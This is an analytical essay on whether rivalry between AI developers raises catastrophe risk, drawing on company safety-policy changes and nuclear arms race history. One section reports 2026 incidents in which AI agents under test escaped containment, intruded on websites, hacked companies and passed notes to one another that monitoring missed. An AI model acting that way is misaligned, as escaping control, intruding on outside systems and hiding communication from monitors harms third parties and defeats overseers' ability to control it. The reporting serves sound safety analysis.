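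That restraint ended within weeks. Google's management declared a "code red". In January 2023, The New York Times described an internal presentation in which the company planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI and to create a faster route through its ethics reviews. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance.

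This episode resembles the theory more closely than any other. A leader was holding back, an entrant arrived, and the leader then planned in writing to take more risk. The best explanation that doesn't involve competition is that Google learned from ChatGPT that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes. A company with no rivals might have released one too after learning that. But this doesn't explain the hurry, or why Google made its announcement a day before Microsoft's.

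The added danger was small, because the chatbots of 2023 were far too weak to cause a catastrophe. Bard's best-known failure was a false statement about a space telescope in its own advertising, after which Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The rivalry may have had a more lasting effect on the speed of AI development. In April 2023 Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, to make faster progress. The merger reduced the number of competitors, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers, but it also gave the combined lab more resources.

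### American labs after DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned at length before answering and that anyone could download. It performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model at a much lower price. A week later, Altman wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released a reasoning model called o3-mini on 31 January and deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February.

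Altman had announced on 17 January, before R1 came out, that outside safety researchers had tested o3-mini and that it would launch in about two weeks. It launched exactly two weeks later, so the release was probably not a quick response to R1. Deep research is a more likely example of one. OpenAI published its safety report on 25 February, more than three weeks after the first customers could use the product. However, those customers were a small group paying $200 a month, and the report came out when OpenAI opened the product to more people. Starting with a limited release is itself a common precaution.

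Altman's statement is good evidence that R1 affected OpenAI's schedule, but it doesn't show which releases moved or whether any lost testing time as a result.

Amodei responded differently, by writing an essay arguing for stricter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. A company can therefore try to slow a rival down instead of speeding up. Most of the race models don't include this option.

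### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published policies in which some safety measures depend on what other developers do. Written policies are stronger evidence than a remark or an anonymous report, because a company has to settle on the wording and outsiders can compare different versions.

Google revised its policy in February 2025. In a post about the new version, Google DeepMind (2025) called the protection of AI systems from theft "a collective-action problem", because one company's security does much less good if others don't match it. In the policy, Google added that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The next version kept the argument but dropped that statement from the passage.

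The revision appeared two weeks after R1, which is probably too soon for R1 to have caused it. Google and other companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

OpenAI added a more explicit clause in April 2025. As OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts it, if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to do four things before or while making such a change:

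- confirm rigorously that the risks in the outside world have really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's

The main requirements in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* apply to models with High or Critical capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must sufficiently reduce that risk before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development.

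The clause makes most sense for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent little. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a second model that might escape adds danger whatever the first one does. Suppose the rival's model carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and OpenAI's carries 1%. OpenAI could let its own risk rise to 3% and still be the more careful company, but the total risk would rise from 6% to 8%, assuming the two catastrophes can't both happen. OpenAI would then decide whether 2 percentage points was a meaningful increase.

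Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update singled out this clause. But the clause matters less if the rest of the policy leaves OpenAI free to do as it likes. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases its conclusion on an analysis of which actions the policy demands, allows or merely encourages. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that reviews safeguards, although a board committee oversees their decisions. The leaders could therefore accept more risk without mentioning a rival, and without the public disclosure that the competitor clause requires.

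The clause is strong evidence that OpenAI expects a careless rival to affect its own precautions. But it is a plan for a possible situation, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has ever lowered a safeguard for this reason.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than its rivals in committing to stop. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as covering both development and deployment.

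Anthropic removed the safety commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that the company, in a statement to Business Insider, also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Companies rarely name competition so plainly as a reason for weakening a safety commitment.

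When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons for replacing the old one. First, the thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

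A lone developer would also have faced all three problems, so they could explain the revision without competition. But a lone developer could have waited for the trial to finish or for the security to become available. Anthropic couldn't wait without falling behind its rivals, so competition made the problems harder to solve. The revision also came in the same month as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the company's announcement doesn't mention.

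Anthropic had warned from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones, so when it dropped them in the 2026 revision, it wasn't reversing an unconditional promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, describes the company's fear that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore changed its policy in response to how it expected rivals to behave. Such expectations can also lead companies into the racing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

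Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with commitments that depend on its position in the race. These commitments cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that have helped double the pace of AI progress. The last row of the table is inferred from what the policy leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
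| --- | --- |
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
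| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one can't show that its model is safe | No promise to delay |

The last row describes a race, where theorists expect induced risk to be highest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that situation, and in April it clarified that the policy leaves it free to pause whenever it thinks fit. But it hasn't promised to pause, so rivals can't count on it doing so. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026), the decision to continue is now at the company's discretion.

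How often the first row could apply depends on how closely rivals follow the leader. Amodei currently estimates, according to WPXI, that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He has access to only one company's unreleased models, so he could be wrong about what competitors have built internally. If he is about right, Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a comparable system, so the promise to use a lead for safety would rarely take effect.

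Later versions of the policy have changed less. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The July version narrowed access to the complete reports from all staff with regular security clearance to at least 200 employees. None of these revisions restored the promise to pause. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January.

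Competition had earlier helped to spread safety policies. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of its own, and that these policies later influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. So even if competition weakened Anthropic's promise in 2026, the company's entry may have led its rivals to adopt safety policies that they would otherwise have adopted later or not at all.

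### Shorter tests and missing reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier models. People familiar with the process told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough as OpenAI came under pressure to keep its competitive edge. The Decoder linked the reports to OpenAI's policy update that month, which added the competitor clause.

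Another explanation in OpenAI's update is that progress in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests to keep up. Shorter tests needn't mean less testing overall, since testing six smaller updates for a month each takes as long in total as testing one large new model for six months.

The risk depends on which tests OpenAI shortened. Automated tests can repeat known checks quickly, but they are less likely to find a danger that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI said it would continue in-depth examinations led by experts. Without a record of the tests for each model, outsiders can't tell whether the extra speed came from better tools or less care.

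Frequent testing can lead to hurried work. Anthropic planned to evaluate its models every three months, but found that this made its teams favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. In its record of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it finished one round of evaluations three days late and that the extra time improved the results, so a missed safety deadline can be a sign of care.

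Some models came out in 2025 without the safety reports that people expected. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a first report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April with no report, saying it was not a frontier model. The next day, in its policy update, OpenAI promised to continue publishing its findings with "each frontier model release", which leaves OpenAI to decide which models the promise covers.

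Competition is a plausible reason for releasing a model before its report is ready, though both companies gave other reasons. A model released without a report may still have been tested. The main problem is that outsiders can't check, which matters for pacing because each company needs to know how careful its rivals are.

Poor documentation is also common. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column on China's AI industry, cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to September 2026. Only 3.6% of them, or about 31, came with a published safety report from the developer. If reports are this rare, a missing one is weak evidence that a developer was responding to a particular rival.

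Chinese companies have recently begun to do more on safety, even though competition remains intense. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent evaluations of severe risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and growing pressure at home, where officials plan new AI legislation.

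According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that the team still exists. Until that disagreement is settled, the report is weak evidence about the effects of competition.

### The agents that escaped in 2026

The Hugging Face break-in was one of several incidents. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported cases since July 2026 in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some of the models reached the internet and intruded on websites, so far without serious consequences.

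The published explanations for these incidents concern missing safeguards, monitoring and testing, not competitive haste. If haste had caused the incidents, they would be the most direct evidence of induced risk. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged intentionally leaving its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Claude models hacked three companies while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that missing safeguards and too little adversarial testing may have contributed to some of the incidents, but he did not name a specific case.

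Developers have a reason to turn off a model's safeguards during testing, because they need to find out the worst it can do. A developer with no rivals would need the same information and could make the same mistake of running the test in an environment that the model could escape.

Haste might still have played a part. OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to each other for months before the break-in, and a company with more time might have found the notes. But OpenAI's report showed that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing, which suggests its tools were also inadequate. None of the explanations Gioino reports traces an incident to a deadline, a competitor's release or a decision to save time.

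The incidents are more informative about how accidents at different companies are related. Four developers reported similar failures within a few months, which suggests that their methods produce similar faults. The correlation that Choi and colleagues call ρ is therefore probably well above zero, which reduces the risk a second developer adds but doesn't eliminate it.

### When companies slowed down

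The same incidents also led companies to hold back, somewhat to their own disadvantage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the company's slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources toward safety.

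Besides pausing training for two weeks, OpenAI suspended much of its research involving Astra and hacking until the work could meet a tougher security standard, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. A company that cared only about the race would have avoided this extra computing. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

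Anthropic's six-week delay is stronger evidence in one respect, because the company said no incident had prompted it. Amodei will extend the delay if progress on safety is unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, although it had kept releasing models in the preceding months. It also let in outside evaluators, another precaution that a company under extreme pressure might have refused.

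These decisions are evidence against the claim that companies with close rivals never slow down. They are consistent with the weaker claim that companies lose more by slowing down when they have rivals. Amodei writes that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real", though he thinks good examples can counteract it.

It isn't clear how much Anthropic gave up. With the contest sensitivity that Gan assumes, a six-week delay would reduce a lab's chance of beating one equally advanced rival from 50% to about 47%. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though possibly for other reasons. The delay was short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Companies may be willing to accept small losses to competitors but not large ones.

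The record also can't show how long a company without rivals would have paused. If such a company would have stopped for a year after the Hugging Face break-in, then competition shortened the pause by most of a year, even though OpenAI's decision looked cautious at the time. A delay can therefore be evidence of restraint even if competition added a good deal of risk by making it shorter.

### Other reasons to hurry

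AI developers face pressure from investors as well as competitors. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. The leading developers will have to earn a profit on that investment, and they need better models to justify their valuations. Even a monopoly would face some of this pressure, since it would also have to repay its investors.

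Pressure from investors is hard to separate from pressure from competitors, because investors expect a company to outpace its competitors and keep customers from switching to cheaper models. A monopoly might also have spent much less. Competition accounts for some of the trillions in spending, so treating investor pressure as a wholly separate cause would understate the effect of a second developer.

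AI itself now also speeds up AI development. The METR researchers who studied Anthropic attributed much of its faster progress to help from AI. A lone developer would have that help too, but could choose to use more of it for safety research instead of for keeping up with rivals.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI argue that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. These benefits may be real, but competition could still affect safety.

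### How strong the evidence is

The grades below separate a rival's effect on a company's behaviour from that behaviour's effect on the risk of catastrophe, because an episode can be strong evidence of the first and almost no evidence of the second.

| Episode | Evidence that rivals changed the company's behaviour | Evidence that this made catastrophe more likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's response to ChatGPT | Strong | Weak, because the systems were not dangerous enough |
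| OpenAI's response to R1 | Moderate for its schedule, weak for its safety work | None |
| Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google | Strong for their plans, none for their use | Weak unless a company uses them |
| Anthropic's removal of its pause promise | Strong, though other reasons contributed | Moderate, because it removed a protection against catastrophe |
| Shorter tests at OpenAI | Moderate, from anonymous accounts | Weak, because better tools may explain part of the change |
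| Missing safety reports | Weak | Weak |
| Escaped agents | None | None, though the incidents show that the systems can be dangerous |
| Training delays in 2026 | Against the claim that rivals always prevent restraint | Against it, if the delays improved safety |

Anthropic's policy change gets the highest overall grade because the company named competition as a reason, the versions of the policy show exactly what changed, and the promise it dropped was specifically about catastrophic risk. But nobody has shown that Anthropic trained a model that the old policy would have stopped. The evidence supports the claim that competition can raise a developer's own risk, but not a numerical estimate of the increase.

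Internal documents could provide much stronger evidence than public statements. For example, a message ordering staff to shorten a safety test to beat a named competitor's launch would show both that the company reduced testing and that it did so because of a rival. Companies have little reason to publish such a message, so it would probably become public only through a lawsuit.

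## Evidence from the nuclear arms race

Governments, unlike companies, eventually declassify many of their internal papers. Papers from the American nuclear programme show officials arguing about how to respond to a rival. They cover a German bomb project that barely existed, a real Soviet one, and a Soviet missile force that American intelligence expected to be at least 35 times its actual size.

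### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, at the urging of the physicist Leo Szilard. German chemists had recently been the first to split the uranium atom, and refugee scientists in America and Britain feared that Hitler would get the weapon first. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. It grew into the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, according to Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022).

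Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the Manhattan Project from Britain, wanted a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. In a 1985 essay, excerpted in Miller's *leaving manhatten project* (2005), he recalled that he had never imagined that the Allies should use it, even against Germany.

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. In June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the Americans expected to have their own. Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists knew as much as the Americans and might have started earlier. The warning also helped his case for speeding up the American programme.

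Compton was right about what the Germans knew, but he misjudged what they would do with it. That same month, Germany decided against an all-out effort. Belfield explains that its leaders thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that they needed the workers and materials elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German project, also couldn't rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

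The Allies took more than two years to become sure of this. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, partly because nobody could find the factories it would have needed. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't treat this as final while any evidence contradicted it. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that America was probably in a race with Germany. By June he was describing that race in the past tense. In November, Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, inspected captured papers and laboratories and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

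Rotblat then asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. No other scientist is known to have quit for that reason. In the *Rotblat Account*, he says the most common reason colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed most of the scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. The Soviet Union had also become a rival. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies.

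These are one man's memories after forty years, and he may also have had personal reasons for leaving. But the dates alone show that the work continued for months after its original justification had gone. In the terms used for AI developers, the German project's own risk was almost zero, but it induced the leader to build a weapon, and that effect continued after the project was no longer a rival. If competition pushes an AI company into a dangerous line of research, the company may not stop when its competitor fails, because by then the research has its own staff, funding and customers.

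How much sooner the bomb arrived is guesswork. Belfield suggests perhaps a decade, arguing that America would not have made such an effort without the scientists' urging and could hardly have justified the cost in peacetime. The Soviet Union then caught up only four years after the war, largely because its spies had obtained so much from the Manhattan Project. America's race against an imaginary rival therefore helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb.

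### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

American officials expected to lose their monopoly on atomic weapons. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, assumed that the monopoly would "inevitably disappear". The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, sooner than officials expected. Three days before President Truman announced the test, intelligence analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

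The test revived interest in a much larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super". An ordinary atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic explosion to ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose atoms release energy when they fuse. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, so the size of the explosion has no natural upper limit. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

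Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, proposed an all-out effort in a memo. Time's *THE ATOM* dates the memo to 5 October, less than two weeks after Truman's announcement. In a *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Strauss wrote that he believed this memo, which followed the news from Russia, had started the debate then under way.

The Commission's scientific advisers met at the end of October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first bombs. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the Super (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They gave it a better than even chance of working within five years, but thought it would mainly be a means of killing civilians. Six wanted America to renounce it unconditionally. These six doubted that building it would deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and thought America's stock of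 atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviets ever used a Super.

The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting all nations to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries would very probably detect a test. Their proposal resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy for AI firms.

In the same report, the committee recommended studying how to produce more material for atomic bombs and working harder to make the bombs usable on the battlefield, so it was not asking for restraint in general.

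The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission split three to two over whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". Lilienthal, the chairman, sent Truman their views that November in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). He and the rest of the majority opposed development at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about controls and to go ahead if that failed. All five agreed on several points that could support either side. They believed that the Soviets knew the principles and could probably build a Super about as fast as America could, and that two programmes would intensify the arms race "in a new way". They also thought that by 1956 the weapon might add little to the area that America could already destroy with atomic bombs.

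Strauss believed America must be as fully armed as any possible enemy, an argument that did not depend on the Super being useful. He thought that if America alone gave up the weapon, the Soviet Union could easily end up as the only country with one. He also thought Soviet leaders would not believe a promise of restraint.

On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The New York Review of Books reports that a secret order in March called for an all-out effort. In January Truman had also ordered a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet Union's probable atomic bombs and possible hydrogen bombs. The resulting National Security Council report, *NSC 68*, called for a huge increase in military spending.

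This is better evidence of a rival's effect than anything in the AI record so far. Officials named the Soviet test as the reason for reconsidering the hydrogen bomb, and within about four months President Truman had overruled the scientists who advised against it. But other events also pushed him in that direction. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York mentions the Soviet-backed coup in Czechoslovakia, the blockade of Berlin and the communist victory in China.

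### What America would have built alone

Nuclear stockpiles grew enormously after the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949, but the timing doesn't prove that a second power caused the growth. The American figures below come from totals the government later declassified, and the Soviet figures are outside estimates.

| End of year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
| --- | --- | --- |
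| 1948 | about 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | about 170 | 1 |
| 1953 | about 1,170 | about 120 |
| 1960 | about 18,600 | about 1,600 |

The American stockpile more than tripled in 1949, mostly because of plans made before the Soviet test. In July 1949, a month before the test, Truman wrote to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council that the military would soon propose a much larger programme, which would need at least $300 million of new plants and about $60 million more a year to run. Truman had not approved it, and asked for advice on whether the country needed it, could afford it and could justify it abroad. The proposal did not depend on the Soviet test, though the test made it harder to refuse.

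America also kept about ten warheads for every Soviet one in both 1953 and 1960. A country that only wanted to match its rival's bombs would have stopped much sooner. America wanted nuclear weapons partly to offset the large Soviet army, which it would have faced even if Stalin had never built a bomb. An America without a nuclear rival is therefore only loosely comparable to an AI company with no competitors.

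The hydrogen bomb has a stronger link to the Soviet test, although scientists at Los Alamos had suggested such a bomb during the war. In June 1945 a panel that included Oppenheimer recommended studying it. Edward Teller, its keenest supporter, wrote to Fermi that October that if such a bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it". Teller was making the replacement argument four years before there was another nuclear power. But the weapon did not get top priority until the Soviet test. Without the test, America would probably have built one eventually, but later and with more time to consider an agreement.

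Whether the delay would have made the world safer depends on what the Soviet Union would have done. Its physicists had started work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision, so American restraint alone would probably not have prevented a Soviet one. America tested its first full hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1955, after a 1953 test of a smaller bomb that used some fusion. York judged that the advisory committee was basically correct. The strongest support for that view is the committee's own argument that a country with hundreds of atomic bombs could safely wait until it detected a rival's test. An AI company with a lead of only a few months has much less time to wait.

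### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America. Within weeks it launched the first satellites. American officials began to fear a "missile gap" in which Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate.

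*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written for the CIA, compares the forecast that American intelligence agencies adopted in February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis showed the Soviet Union had.

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140 to 200 | 185 |
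| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250 to 350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350 to 450 | 640 |

An expert panel had expected 20 to 30 new Soviet missile tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace rather than as a crash effort, yet it still allowed for a force of 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. It had revised its view of the programme's speed without questioning whether the Soviets wanted to deploy that missile in large numbers. They had decided to build very few, because the missile was too cumbersome, and to wait for a better design.

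The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error by boasting in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. Two CIA officials accepted this as fact in a paper that June. A weaker competitor has good reason to exaggerate, because appearing strong brings some of the advantages of being strong. Khrushchev's exaggeration also gave the United States, the stronger side, a reason to build more.

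American politics made a low estimate of Soviet missile numbers hard to defend. In January 1960 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told senators that the Soviet Union had about ten operational missiles. Senator Lyndon Johnson asked why the way of measuring the threat had changed, and a hostile cross-examination lasted until the evening. A week later, a CIA official reported that nobody had identified any Soviet launch sites. By April, a group set up to re-examine the evidence had found only one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam. Low estimates are hard to prove because a missile that nobody has found may still exist, and Groves had the same difficulty with the German bomb.

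Better information eventually settled most of the argument. After satellites photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963, and the true number was 91. The Air Force, which would have operated many of the American missiles built in response, dissented and predicted about 250.

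By Daniel Ellsberg's count, America had about 40 operational ICBMs in 1961 and the Soviet Union had four, so the missile gap was in America's favour. Ellsberg, who analysed nuclear strategy at the think tank RAND, found that the new evidence undermined years of his work. Belfield describes RAND's staff working through the night because they believed they were saving the world. Ellsberg and a colleague declined RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to use it.

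Belfield thinks the scare brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by around five years. That seems too strong a claim about development, because America was already building an ICBM and first attempted to fly it in June 1957, two months before the Soviet Union succeeded. The scare more plausibly affected how many ICBMs America built and how fast. An earlier panic about bombers had a similar result. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers, and America expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in all.

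Belfield chose these cases as warnings, not as a fair sample of arms races, and acknowledges that intelligence estimates can also be too low. The Soviet atomic bomb, for example, arrived about four years before Americans expected it. The cases therefore show that leaders can badly misjudge a rival they can't observe, not that feared rivals usually turn out to be imaginary. Overestimating a rival is the more dangerous mistake when leaders respond by racing.

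Theorists disagree about whether rivals are safer when they know each other's strength. In the missile case, ignorance clearly made things worse for a time, but correcting it may also have done harm. In October 1961 a senior American official said publicly that America was well ahead. Belfield suggests that Soviet leaders took this as a deliberate humiliation, and that it may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later.

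### What a second nuclear power may have prevented

The United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities when no other country had such weapons. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the Soviet Union acquired one. A defender of the second entrant can argue that the Soviet bomb helped prevent further use, because each side knew that an attack would bring retaliation. Rotblat had hoped that a bomb would deter Germany in the same way. Dean made the same argument for the Super, suggesting that Soviet leaders might put off a war if they knew that a single American weapon could obliterate Moscow.

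If deterrence worked in both directions, the Soviet bomb made the United States, the leader in the race, less likely to use nuclear weapons deliberately. The induced risk of deliberate American use in the earlier sum would then be negative.

The history is also consistent with other explanations. America did not use the bomb during the last four years of its monopoly either, even when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. It had few bombs for much of that time, and its leaders may have been reluctant to kill so many people again. Deterrence also did not remove the danger. President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Even if he overstated it tenfold, the chance was still at least 3% in a crisis that lasted less than two weeks.

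A second nuclear power can also make nuclear weapons less likely to be used and still increase the expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lone nuclear power has a 20% chance of using a few bombs over several decades and killing a million people, while two nuclear powers have a 2% chance of fighting a war that kills 100 million. The second power makes nuclear use ten times less likely but raises the expected number of deaths from 200,000 to 2 million.

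America and the Soviet Union reached agreements on nuclear weapons despite their rivalry. In 1963 they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1972 the two rivals agreed on their first limits on nuclear arms. Belfield traces the 1972 agreement partly to scholars who had worked out the theory of arms control around 1960 and then gone into government.

The agreements took a long time and covered only part of the problem. The 1946 plan for international control failed, which Belfield attributes to American indifference as well as Stalin's distrust. The 1972 limits came 23 years after the first Soviet test, by which time the two sides were much closer in strength, and both still had thousands of warheads. This fits the model in which evenly matched rivals find it easier to hold back together, but it gives less reason to hope that two AI companies will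 agree before either builds something dangerous. The test ban is more encouraging. It dealt with radioactive fallout, which harmed the testing countries as well as everyone else, and the powers could agree to stop that harm while continuing to compete.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Deterrence works on a government that is deciding whether to attack. It can't prevent an accident, and a misaligned AI system that escapes its developer isn't carrying out the developer's decision. The deterrence that a second nuclear power provides therefore has little bearing on catastrophe as this discussion defines it. It is more like a benefit claimed for a second AI developer, that it prevents a single group from seizing power.

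The difference also weakens Strauss's case for matching the enemy, which assumed that a hydrogen bomb would serve whoever owned it. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, compares the AI race to several cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or hostile soldiers. Seeing another city pull one in is a poor reason to do the same. The comparison may overstate the case, since a city that expects soldiers from its neighbour's horse to attack everyone may think it has little left to lose. But it shows why a rival's progress doesn't necessarily make one's own progress any safer.

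Nuclear scientists did consider accidents that would hurt everyone. American physicists studied the possibility of igniting the atmosphere, as Heisenberg had, and concluded that it wouldn't happen. In November 1949 the Commission warned Truman that as few as ten Supers might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere with radioactivity. About two weeks later, Strauss told him that newer studies put the number at many hundreds. Physicists could at least calculate such effects before building the weapon, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating how likely a given model is to escape control.

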